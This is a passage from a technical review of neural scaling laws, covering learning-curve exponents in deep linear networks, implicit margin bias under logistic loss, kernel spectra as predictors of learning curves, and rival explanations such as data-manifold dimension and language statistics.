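Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, concluded that linear networks of any depth have the same exponent, 2s/(1 + s), on hard tasks. Watanabe and colleagues trace this conclusion to a formula for the kernel's growth that holds only for two layers. In a network with L layers, the shared factor is the norm of the learned slopes to the power 2(L − 1)/L, and the exponent becomes

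sL/(1 + s(L − 1)).

For the target with a = 3 and b = 2, this gives an exponent of 0.50 for two layers, 0.60 for three and 0.67 for four, and the exponent approaches 1 as layers are added. On easy tasks, the exponent is s at every depth.

Experiments may not show the full gain. From very small initial weights, networks with three or more layers start with a plateau whose length grows as a power of the inverse initial size, and time in the law is measured from the end of this plateau. Ordinary initial weights avoid the long plateau, but the new exponent appears only after each layer has outgrown its initial size. With 10,000 input dimensions and the same target, a layer can grow about 100-fold in a two-layer network but only about tenfold in a four-layer one. In simulations, the fitted exponents approached the predicted values as the dimension increased, but more slowly in deeper networks.

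Watanabe and colleagues also trained deep linear networks on a regression task built from CIFAR-5M, with s of about 0.48. Deeper networks had steeper loss curves, and the curves nearly coincided when plotted against effective time. In ReLU networks, depth lowered the late loss for s = 0.6 but made no consistent difference for s = 1.4. This contrast was weaker than in linear networks.

### The best exponent any method can reach

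When outcomes are noisy, the classical limit for linear regression is an error of n^(−(b−1)/b). Recent work finds the same exponent for networks that learn features when the inputs have equal variance in all directions and only the target follows a power law.

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies the weights that minimise the training loss plus weight decay, rather than the training process. One of its models is a diagonal network, in which each slope is a product uv. For a given slope w, the smallest value of u² + v² is 2|w|, so weight decay on u and v penalises the absolute size of the slopes. This is the lasso penalty, which sets many small slopes to exactly zero. With the best penalty strength, the error falls as n^(−(b−1)/b), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the penalty is too weak, the network fits the noise, and the error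 rises as n approaches the number of inputs d. Once n exceeds about d^b, the network has learned every direction, and the error falls as d/n.

A diagonal network has one slope per input, so it doesn't need to find the directions of the target. The paper's other model, a network with squared activations, has to learn these directions, and its error follows the same law with n/d in place of n because each unknown direction has d components to estimate. Learning the directions therefore takes d times as many examples but doesn't change the exponent. The derivation extends known formulas beyond the range where mathematicians have proved them, but simulations with up to 800 inputs agree closely with the result.

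*Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) then proved this limit for a broader class of targets, sums of symmetric functions along unknown directions. The j-th direction becomes detectable at about j^b·d examples. A method based on the eigenvectors of a data matrix reaches the limit even when the functions are unknown, and it corresponds to gradient descent with very small steps on a modified loss.

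In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) obtained the same exponent for wide target networks with activations such as tanh, though by a heuristic argument. They also trained ordinary networks with Adam on a target network with 100 hidden units. The trained networks came close to the best possible error when their width matched the number of target units that could be learned from the data, while wider networks overfitted.

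If b is below a, SGD with fixed features can also reach this limit by reusing the data. For a = 3 and b = 2, this takes about a thousand passes over a million examples. Feature learning therefore saves training time more than it saves data when the eigenvectors of the data are already the right directions. Bordelon and colleagues find this too in their noiseless model, where the error after very long training on a fixed data set has the same exponent with or without feature learning.

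### Reweighting and discovery

One objection is that the models with faster exponents in training time don't discover any features. Bordelon and colleagues acknowledge that their model only reweights the features it starts with. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes kernel rescaling, which changes the kernel's overall size, from kernel adaptation, which changes it differently in different directions, depending on the data. The two-layer network's larger exponent comes from rescaling, since fixed features under gradient flow would produce the same curve if their learning rate grew as t^(1−p). Squared weights do adapt the kernel, but only along input coordinates that the theorem assumes are the right directions.

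Networks with squared or higher-order activations can learn unknown directions, and their errors still follow power laws. But those results assume that the inputs have equal variance in every direction, so they don't show how learning these directions would change an exponent that depends on the data's spectrum. Ren and colleagues leave the combination of unknown directions and a power-law data spectrum to future work.

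On CIFAR-5M, the network may have improved faster than the theory predicts because it learned features outside the span of its initial ones. As it trained, the eigenvectors of its kernel became more aligned with the task, and the top eigenvector accounted for a growing share of the target. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that a model that can learn such features might explain the faster improvement, but they have not solved one.

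## What does implicit bias do in classification?

Most of the results so far concern squared loss, but classifiers usually train with logistic loss or its many-class version, cross-entropy. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, logistic loss has no minimum, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction slowly turns toward the solution with the widest margin. In a simple classifier, the error rate on new data falls as a power of the size of the weights, even though all directions of the data have the same variance.

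### A loss with no minimum

Suppose each example has a label y of +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of w·x. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), which shrinks as y(w·x) grows but never reaches zero. For a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, gradient flow from w = 0 gives w + e^w = t + 1. The weight grows as the logarithm of time, from 4.6 at t = 100 to 9.2 at t = 10,000. The loss falls as 1/t, from 0.010 to 0.0001 over the same period. A single weight is therefore enough to produce a power law, at least in the training loss, whereas under squared loss the error of a single weight decays exponentially.

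A data set is linearly separable if some weight vector w puts every example on the correct side of the boundary w·x = 0. The margin of an example x with label y = ±1 is y(w·x) divided by the norm of w, which is its distance from the boundary if it is on the correct side. The margin of a classifier is the smallest margin among its training examples. Suppose the inputs (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) have label +1 and their negatives have label −1. Weights along (1, 0) separate the data with a margin of 0.5, while weights along (1, 1) have a margin of 1.41, the widest possible.

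Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on separable data finds this widest margin. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y(w·x) of at least 1 on every training example. In the example, ŵ is (0.5, 0.5). The remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets.

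Gradient descent converges to the widest-margin direction because each example pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^(−y(w·x)). If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, the nearer one pulls 2.7 times as hard when the weights have norm 1, and 22,000 times as hard when they have norm 10. Late in training, only the examples nearest to the boundary still move the weights, so the final direction is a weighted sum of those examples, and only the widest-margin direction has this form.

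The weights turn toward their final direction very slowly. Their distance from it shrinks as 1/log t, so halving the distance reached after a thousand steps can take until step one million, by which time the training loss has fallen another thousandfold. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that increasing the step size to offset the vanishing gradients improves this rate to log t/√t. They also found that gradient descent doesn't converge to the widest margin when the loss has a sufficiently heavy tail.

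The final fit can depend on the starting weights under squared loss, but under logistic loss the final direction of the weights depends on neither the starting weights nor the step size, as long as the steps are small enough for training to converge.

### Error rate and loss can move apart

The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weights, but the loss also depends on their norm. If the widest-margin classifier gets some new examples wrong, the loss on those examples grows in proportion to the norm. The test loss can therefore rise while the error rate falls. Soudry and colleagues observed this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

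| Passes over the data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the last layer | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error rate | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error rate | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The theorem covers only linear classifiers and a few special cases of deeper ones, such as networks in which only one layer is trained. Nam and colleagues describe how Lyu and Li extended it to networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, the margin of such networks, divided by a suitable norm, kept growing after the training error had reached zero.

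A wide margin on the training data doesn't guarantee a low error on new data. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies noisy labels in models with more weights than examples. The training data are then separable only because the model can fit the noise. If training continues forever, the test loss grows without limit. In one class of such problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least about 1/√(log n) for n examples. Going from a thousand examples to a trillion only halves this bound. Well-timed early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach a given excess error rate, so the intermediate stages of training can matter more than the widest-margin limit.

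### A perceptron at each norm

D'Amico and colleagues studied these intermediate stages in a perceptron, a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x. Each of the d inputs is randomly +1 or −1, and a fixed "teacher" perceptron labels the n training examples without noise. The error rate on new examples is the angle between the trained weights and the teacher's, divided by 180°.

The paper first fixes the norm r of the weights and finds the direction with the lowest logistic loss. It measures r so that the outputs w·x have a standard deviation of r. The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. As r increases, the solution passes through three known learning rules:

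- At very small norms, the loss is almost linear in y(w·x), so every example counts equally. The best direction is the sum of all inputs multiplied by their labels. This is Hebbian learning.
- At an intermediate norm, the error rate is lowest and matches that of the Bayes-optimal predictor, the best possible on average given the data.
- At very large norms, the solution approaches the widest margin, and its error rate is higher than at the best norm.

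Ordinary training, in which the norm is free to grow, produced a similar curve. This is the implicit bias during training, by which the network at each stage resembles the best solution with the same norm. D'Amico and colleagues describe the resemblance as mainly qualitative.

Theorems so far give only loose support for the resemblance. Wu and colleagues compared gradient descent after t steps of size η with the minimum of the loss plus a ridge penalty of strength 1/(ηt). Each penalised solution has the lowest loss of any weight vector with the same norm. For any smooth convex loss, the two weight vectors are at most 45° apart, and their norms differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. But in the perceptron, two weight vectors 45° apart classify a quarter of all inputs differently, so the theorem can't guarantee similar error curves.

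### Power laws in the norm

When there are many examples per input, the error rate at a fixed norm is proportional to

(r·n/d)^(−1/2), for r well above 1 and well below n/d.

The squared angle to the teacher is proportional to the average squared slope of the loss, divided by n/d. At norm r, the slope is substantial only for examples within about 1/r of the boundary, which make up roughly 1/r of the data. Quadrupling the norm therefore halves the angle, and with it the error rate.

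The Hebbian error rate falls as (n/d)^(−1/2). Dividing each error curve by this rate gives a relative error that initially follows r^(−1/2) for every large n/d. The best norm grows in proportion to n/d. If we also divide each curve's norm by its best norm and its error by its lowest error, the entire curves coincide.

These regularities determine how the lowest error depends on the amount of data. Suppose the relative error on the shared early curve falls as r^(−γ₁), and the best norm grows as n^γ₂. A tenth of the best norm, say, is still on the early curve, so the error there is proportional to the best norm to the power −γ₁. Because the rescaled curves coincide, the lowest error is a fixed fraction of the error at that point. It therefore falls as

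n^(−γ₁γ₂).

For the perceptron, γ₁ = 1/2 and γ₂ = 1, so the relative error falls as n^(−1/2). The Hebbian error it is measured against also falls as n^(−1/2), so the actual error rate falls as 1/n. In ordinary training, the fitted values were 0.49 for γ₁ and 0.96 ± 0.25 for γ₂. D'Amico and colleagues could not measure the data exponent directly in that setting because the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the norm.

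With squared loss, the same perceptron showed neither power law. Its norm grew to a fixed value and stopped, and the best norm was the same for every amount of data.

### From norm to training time

Once the norm r grows only as log t, where t is the number of training steps, an error proportional to r^(−1/2) falls as (log t)^(−1/2). This is slower than any negative power of t, so the power law in the norm does not produce a power law in training steps.

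Earlier in training, the norm r can grow faster. Suppose the weights already point in the right direction and there are so many examples that some lie at every distance from the boundary. Only the examples within about 1/r of the boundary still have a substantial loss, so the average loss is proportional to 1/r. Its slope with respect to r is proportional to 1/r², so under gradient flow r grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

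*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this exponent for cross-entropy with many possible outcomes. It applies when the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few outcomes and the model's weights are large but still much smaller than the ideal ones. The data don't need a power-law spectrum. If the perceptron's norm grows the same way, its error rate should fall as t^(−1/6) until the norm is comparable to n/d, but neither paper tests this combination.

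Liu and colleagues also fitted the test loss of Pythia models during training, measuring time as the sum of the step sizes. After subtracting a constant for each model, they found exponents very close to 1/3. The spread of the models' outputs at first grew roughly as t^(1/3), as the theory predicts, but then stopped while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Growing weights therefore can't explain the later part of the curve. Liu and colleagues attribute it to changes in the direction of the weights, which they support with simulations but have not derived.

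### Tests on image classifiers

D'Amico and colleagues looked for the perceptron's regularities in three kinds of deep network: a simple convolutional network, a ResNet (a convolutional network with connections that skip layers) and a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. They trained each on subsets of up to 48,000 images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained for 500 or 1,000 passes over the data, without weight decay, and kept model sizes fixed.

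They used spectral complexity as the norm. It is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input, corrected for how many columns of the weight matrices are substantially in use. Earlier work had shown that dividing margins by spectral complexity is a suitable way to compare them in deep networks.

For each network and image set, the early parts of the error curves followed the same power law in spectral complexity, regardless of the amount of data. These early parts coincided without being divided by a Hebbian error, unlike in the perceptron. The full curves for large data sets coincided after each was rescaled by its lowest point. The table gives the exponents from fits that allow for constant floors.

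| Network | Images | γ₁ (error against norm) | γ₂ (best norm against data) | γ₁γ₂ | Measured data exponent | Uncertainty of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | MNIST | 0.59 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 0.112 | 1.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ResNet | MNIST | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
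| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.31 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer | MNIST | 0.139 | 3.41 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Transformer | CIFAR-10 | 0.0124 | 18.4 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Transformer | CIFAR-100 | 0.0068 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The paper calls all nine pairs compatible. In two of them, the ResNet on CIFAR-100 and the transformer on MNIST, the difference is at least twice the uncertainty.

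The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the product has to equal the data exponent if the early curves coincide and the rescaled curves have the same shape. All three exponents also come from the same training runs. The table therefore tests whether the regularities are consistent with each other, but it doesn't predict the data exponent from the images or the architecture. In almost all cases, the fits also cover a narrow range of data, from about 26,000 images to less than twice that number. In a separate set of runs with slightly different data sizes, the measured exponent for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was 0.18 instead of 0.25.

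The values of γ₁ and γ₂ mean little separately, because replacing the norm with its square would halve γ₁ and double γ₂ without changing their product. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, doubling the data multiplies the best spectral complexity by about 350,000, because this norm is a product of contributions from many layers.

The choice of norm affects the product. On CIFAR-10, four other norms also gave an early power law and coinciding rescaled curves, but most of their products did not match the measured values. They were between 0.08 and 0.12 for the convolutional network, where the measured value was 0.18, and between 0.63 and 0.75 for the ResNet, where it was 0.50. In their conference slides, D'Amico and colleagues go further and say that the other norms do not show the two power laws. Either way, the result depends on using spectral complexity as the norm, and no calculation for deep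 networks explains why this norm should work.

### Weight decay and the optimiser

Moderate weight decay on CIFAR-10 did not change the shape of the curves, although the norm no longer always increased. The products usually stayed near the measured exponents. The clear exception was the ResNet with the strongest weight decay tested on it, for which the product was 0.27 and the measured exponent was 0.53. D'Amico and colleagues had trouble training this network long enough with weight decay.

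The main experiments used Adam or a variant of it. A test of the optimiser's effect used SGD instead, but only for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, SGD raised γ₁ from 0.21 to 0.47 and lowered γ₂ from 1.32 to 0.43. Their product was 0.20, close to the measured data exponent of 0.23. SGD also needed many more passes over the data. The optimiser thus changed the path and the training time much more than the data exponent.

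This is somewhat surprising, because Adam can favour a different margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, studied linear classifiers trained by Adam on the whole data set at each step. At first, Adam's steps are nearly the same size for every weight, which favours a wide margin relative to the largest weight. Adam also adds a small constant, by default 10^(−8), when it rescales the gradients. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent, but the direction of the weights takes far longer to turn toward the ordinary widest margin. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that Adam with one example per step can reach the ordinary widest margin on some data sets. So it is unclear which margin the deep networks were approaching.

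### A kind of solution or an order of learning?

Under squared loss, the power law in time comes from many directions being learned at different speeds. The perceptron has no such spread, because its inputs all have the same variance and its target is a single direction. The error of a linear model trained on the same task with squared loss and unlimited data would therefore decay exponentially. The perceptron's power law arises because fewer and fewer examples influence the weights as their norm grows. The bias concerns which solution goes with each norm, not the order in which directions are learned.

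The spectrum still matters under logistic loss. Wu and colleagues bounded the excess loss of early-stopped gradient descent in terms of the exponents a and b. For hard tasks, the bound falls as n^(−(b−1)/(a+b−1)), apart from logarithmic factors. With a = b = 2, its exponent is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for regression with noisy outcomes. For easy tasks, the bound falls as n^(−a/(a+1)). Wu and colleagues don't expect these bounds to capture the true trade-off between stopping too early and too late, because the equations no longer separate into independent directions. The bounds also don't cover a power law in the norm, and the perceptron calculation leaves out the spectrum, so it is still unknown how the two effects combine.

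## Do measured spectra predict the learning curves of deep networks?

If we know a and b, we can use the formula s = (b − 1)/a to predict the exponent of a network's learning curve before we train it. Researchers have measured a and b for image data and compared the predicted exponents with those of trained models. The predictions are accurate as long as the features stay fixed, but networks that learn features improve faster than the formula predicts from their initial spectra.

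### How the test works

The test starts with the n × n matrix of kernel values for all pairs of n images. The eigenvalues of this matrix, divided by n, approximate those of the kernel. The squared projection of the labels onto the k-th eigenvector, as a fraction of the total, estimates the k-th error share. On log-log axes, the eigenvalues have a slope of −a. The individual shares are irregular, so researchers usually plot the total share beyond the k-th direction, which has a slope of −(b − 1). For a network, the kernel is normally the tangent kernel at the start of training.

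For example, *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) measured the tangent kernel of a ResNet on CIFAR-5M. The eigenvalues fell as k^(−2.0) and the remaining share fell as k^(−0.15), so a is 2.0, b is 1.15 and s is 0.075.

Small samples limit such predictions. The late part of the learning curve depends on directions with small eigenvalues, but the matrix has only n eigenvalues, and the smallest are unreliable. If the first K directions are reliable and the largest eigenvalue is 1, the prediction holds until about ηt = K^a/2, when gradient descent reaches direction K. For K = 1,000, that limit is 500,000 if a is 2 but only about 4,000 if a is 1.3. Label noise also spreads evenly over all n eigenvectors, which makes the estimated shares level off in the tail even if the true shares keep falling.

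When b is close to 1, small errors in b also have a large effect on s. If the ResNet's remaining share fell as k^(−0.10) instead of k^(−0.15), s would be a third smaller.

Even a good straight-line fit can give the wrong exponent. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, studied a case with a known answer. They take Gaussian inputs with eigenvalues k^(−a), where a is above 1, mix them at random and apply a polynomial of degree p to each mixture. They proved that the k-th eigenvalue of the resulting features is, up to constant factors,

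(log^(p−1)(k + 1)/k)^a

for nearly all directions. The exponent is still a, but for inputs with a = 1.31 and polynomials of degree 2 or 3, straight lines fitted to directions 11 to 200 gave exponents between 1.06 and 1.17. With b = 1.5, using 1.10 instead of 1.31 would raise the predicted s from 0.38 to 0.45.

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, mention other distributions that can look like power laws, including log-normal distributions and power laws with an exponential cutoff. They computed tangent kernels for three image networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the density of eigenvalues dropped exponentially near zero. If this cutoff comes from the networks, they have fewer very slow directions than a power law implies, and their learning curves should eventually bend downward. But 1,000 images give only 1,000 eigenvalues,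 so the cutoff may come from the sample.

### Spectra of images, text and hidden layers

Paquette and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 are close to power laws over the range they fitted. The table lists them with the ResNet's tangent kernel and a spectrum for text.

| Spectrum | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pixels, directions 1 to 100 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10 pixels, directions 11 to 200 | 1.35 |
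| Last layer of a trained ResNet-20 | 1.40 |
| Last layer of a trained convolutional network | 1.46 |
| Last layer of a trained fully connected network | 1.53 |
| Tangent kernel of an untrained ResNet on CIFAR-5M | 2.0 |
| Word frequencies in text | About 1 |

These exponents aren't interchangeable. The pixel spectrum determines the learning speeds of a linear model that takes pixels as inputs, while the learning speeds of a wide network with fixed features depend on the spectrum of its tangent kernel. The exponent for text comes from Zipf's law, which gives the spectrum of Kunstner and Bach's word-pair model but not that of a transformer. Paquette and colleagues also list language models' internal representations among objects with power-law spectra.

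The data alone don't determine the exponent. Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that different architectures trained on the same data have different spectra. Training also changes the spectrum. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026) showed this in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* by solving the training equations of a very wide two-layer linear network with as many outputs as inputs.

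In their model, the spectrum of the hidden layer starts with exponent a. When the network begins to learn a group of directions, their local exponent rises towards 2a + b. It then falls to b if mainly the first layer learns, or to (a + b)/2 if both layers do. For a = 2 and b = 3, the exponent starts at 2, rises towards 7 and ends at 3 or 2.5. Strong directions go through these stages first, and sufficiently weak ones always keep exponent a, so one spectrum can have several slopes at once. With fixed features, the exponent hardly changes. In simulations of a nonlinear network, the exponent also changed from a to b over a limited range of directions.

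A single line fitted to such a broken power law mixes exponents from different stages of learning. Single power-law fits to brain data may also mix exponents. In 2025, Pospisil and Pillow reanalysed recordings from the mouse visual cortex and found that a broken power law fitted better than a single one.

### Predictions for fixed features

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, first tested models with 4,000 random ReLU features on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They put all the measured eigenvalues and error shares, rather than fitted exponents, into an exact formula for one-pass SGD that includes sampling noise. The formula assumes Gaussian features, which these were not, but the predicted curves agreed closely with training at different step sizes, batch sizes and levels of label noise. As a control, they trained the same kind of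 model on random vectors with equal variance in all 784 input dimensions. It learned much more slowly, so the fast learning on images depended on the structure of the data.

They then tested networks with 500 units per layer. For each architecture, they computed the infinite-width tangent kernel on 10,000 MNIST images, fitted a and b, and compared t^(−s) with the test loss. The slopes agreed well. Deeper networks learned faster because their eigenvalues fell more slowly, while the target's spectrum was nearly the same across depths. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had a larger exponent than a fully connected one, this time because less of the target lay along its weak directions. The spectra therefore predicted differences between architectures as well as the general shape of the curves. However, the networks reused a finite training set, whereas the formula for s assumes new examples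 at every step.

Bahri and colleagues tested the exponents for data and model size instead of training time. If outcomes are noiseless and training continues to the end, n examples determine roughly the first n directions. The error is then about n^(−(b−1)), and it has the same exponent in the number of features N. To vary the spectrum, they pooled the pixels of MNIST images into blocks of various sizes, then trained random-feature models on the results. The target was a random combination of the features, so b equalled a and both exponents should have been a − 1. The measurements supported this. Because the artificial target had the right error shares by construction, the experiment tested only the effect of the eigenvalues.

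Scaling exponents for data and width don't always depend on the spectrum. Bahri and colleagues predict that for a small network trained on a large data set, the gap to the loss with unlimited data shrinks as 1/n. They also predict that the gap to the infinite-width loss shrinks as 1/width when a very wide network is trained on few examples. Both gaps come from random fluctuations around a smooth limit. Experiments with several architectures, losses and image sets gave exponents close to 1.

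They also grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader classes, which changed the task but not the images. This had no visible effect on the data exponent, whereas adding noise to CIFAR-10 images had a strong effect. The grouping result fits the spectral account if all the groupings have the same b. This is plausible because Velikanov and Yarotsky found that every target with a jump across a smooth boundary has the same b when the inputs are smoothly distributed.

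For the ResNet in the first example, Bordelon and colleagues predicted a compute exponent of 0.05, using the formula (b − 1)/(a + 1) from their model. At that exponent, halving the error would take about a million times more compute. ResNets of various widths, trained to separate living things from objects, closely followed this prediction when they were linearised so that their features stayed fixed. When the same networks were allowed to learn features, the loss fell considerably faster with compute.

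These tests all require the kernel's spectrum. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) approximates it from the covariance of the pixels. For Gaussian inputs and a wide enough kernel, the eigenfunctions are nearly products of Hermite polynomials, one for each principal component (the coordinate of an image along an eigenvector of the pixel covariance). Each eigenfunction's eigenvalue is the product of the components' variances, each raised to the degree of its polynomial, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the total degree.

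For example, suppose these constants are 1 and two components have variances of 0.2 and 0.02. A linear function of the weaker component has eigenvalue 0.02, and a quadratic function of the stronger one has eigenvalue 0.2² = 0.04. The kernel method therefore learns the quadratic function first.

Karkada and colleagues used labelled images to estimate how much of the target lies along each polynomial, then predicted the test error for each number of examples. The predictions closely matched the test error of kernel regression on CIFAR-5M, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, they gave the right number of examples as well as the right exponent. The approximation was less accurate on MNIST and on tables of measurements, whose components are less Gaussian than those of complex photographs.

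This is the most complete way to predict a learning curve from raw data, but it applies to kernel methods. In networks that learned features, the eigenvalues still predicted the order in which they learned the polynomials, but learning time scaled as λ^(−1/2) instead of 1/λ.

### Networks that improve faster than their kernels

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared a convolutional network with its own kernels at telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M. They trained the network, a linearised copy and the infinite-width kernel with the same optimiser, stopped each at its best point and measured the error rate for different numbers of training images.

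| Model | Data exponent | Reduction in error with 100 times more images |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised network | 0.185 | 2.3-fold |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 2.7-fold |
| Ordinary network | 0.307 | 4.1-fold |

The difference persisted when they varied the network's width from 16 to 1,024 channels, changed the learning rate, removed momentum, used the whole training set at every step or trained to convergence. The network's exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.33 across these changes.

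Their networks must behave like the infinite-width kernel when wide enough. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards the kernel's. They saw a stronger rise on a house-number task with 1,000 images, where they could train wider networks. The infinite-width theory therefore describes the right limit, but networks of ordinary width are far from it and perform better.

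Even a kernel taken from a trained network doesn't predict the network's learning curve. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 to about a million images, extracted the tangent kernel from each and used it to fit a separate set of 500 images. The kernels kept improving with the number of images used to train the networks. When that number was fixed, the kernel's data exponent remained below the network's. A theory that explains the network's learning curve therefore has to include features that keep improving with more data.

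These results refute the assumption that the initial spectrum determines the exponent of a network of ordinary width. They are consistent with the derivation of a learning curve from a fixed spectrum, which the experiments with kernels and linearised networks support.

These results also count against the idea that feature learning only speeds up the learning of the initial features. In the two-layer model of Bordelon and colleagues, feature learning leaves the data exponent unchanged after long training on a fixed data set. But Vyas and colleagues found a larger data exponent even at convergence, 0.292 compared with 0.219 for the infinite-width kernel. The comparison is loose because the theory concerns squared error and the experiment measured error rates. Still, the larger exponent is more consistent with networks that learn new features than with networks that only reweight their initial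 ones.

If a network can skip directions, even exact error shares don't determine the exponent of its learning curve. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) ranks directions by their error shares, which fall as k^(−b) with rank k. Suppose a network has learned N directions, and the first one it skipped has rank proportional to N^ρ, with ρ at most 1. The error then falls as a power of N whose exponent can be anywhere from ρ(b − 1) to the smaller of b − 1 and ρb. For b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the range is 0.15 to 0.40. Predicting the curve would also require knowing which directions the network learns beyond the first one it skips.

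### Rival explanations

Several other theories predict power laws, so a learning curve that is straight on log-log axes does not favor the spectral account over them. But the theories make different predictions about what changes the exponent.

Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the learning curve's exponent depends on the dimension d of the data manifold, the curved surface near which real inputs lie. In Bahri and colleagues' version of the argument, the distance from a new input to the nearest of n training examples shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). If the model is accurate to first order around each example, its error grows as the square of this distance, so its squared loss grows as the fourth power and falls with n as n^(−4/d). Networks trained to imitate other networks followed this law closely, but the relation was less clear on standard image sets. Bordelon and Pehlevan quote dimensions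 of about 14 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, which give exponents of 0.29 and 0.11.

The spectral account also depends on the dimension, which limits how slowly the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel can fall. The two accounts give different predictions if we keep the inputs fixed and make an already smooth target smoother. This raises b, so the spectral account predicts a larger data exponent, while the linear interpolation argument still gives 4/d.

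**The frequency of facts.** Hutter's 2021 model is a learner that stores separate facts in a table. In its simplest form, the learner answers correctly about any fact it has seen at least once. If fact k comes up with probability pₖ, the expected error after n examples is

Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ ≈ Σ pₖ·exp(−npₖ).

When pₖ falls as k^(−(1+γ)), this is the spectral sum with a = b = 1 + γ, up to constants, so the exponent is γ/(1 + γ). The two theories give the same curve on new data but differ on repeated data. A repeated example adds nothing to the table, whereas the spectral theory predicts that on hard tasks it is nearly as useful as a new one. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text helps, which is evidence against learning each fact at first sight, but not against discrete-skill models in which a skill takes many examples to learn.

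Barkeshli and colleagues also found power-law learning curves for random walks on graphs, even when the data had no explicit power-law structure, so uneven frequencies can't be the only source of power laws. The spectral account could still apply, because a network's kernel can have a power-law spectrum on evenly distributed inputs. Measuring the kernel's spectrum on the random walks would test this.

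**The statistics of language.** Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two properties of a text. The first is the correlation between tokens n positions apart, which falls as n^(−β). In a training set of P tokens, chance correlations have a size of about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect real ones only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). The second is the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens, which approaches its limit as n^(−γ). If the model makes good use of all tokens within the detectable distance, its excess loss falls as

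P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and 0.265 on Wikipedia articles. They trained small transformers of two designs from scratch on these texts, and the slopes of the learning curves were close to the predicted ones, especially when the context was long. No parameter in the formula was fitted to these curves, although γ was estimated from the losses of trained models. They expect the formula to fail for kernel methods, which would need too many examples to make good use of long contexts.

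To distinguish the two theories, researchers can limit the context to n tokens and measure how much training text the model can use before its loss levels off. The language theory predicts an amount proportional to n^(2β). In the spectral theory, the amount depends on the kernel's weakest directions and need not be related to β. The existing measurements favour the language theory. When Cagnetta and colleagues divided the amount of data by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ), the curves for different context lengths nearly coincided. This rescaling ignores the uncertainty that remains with unlimited context, so the agreement may not extend to much larger data sets.

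Liu, Liu and Gore proposed in 2025 that the power-law relationship between loss and model size can come from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The vectors for different features then overlap and interfere. Random vectors in m dimensions have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so a loss proportional to the squared overlaps falls as 1/m, even if the features' frequencies don't follow a power law. According to Wang, several families of open language models show the expected overlaps.

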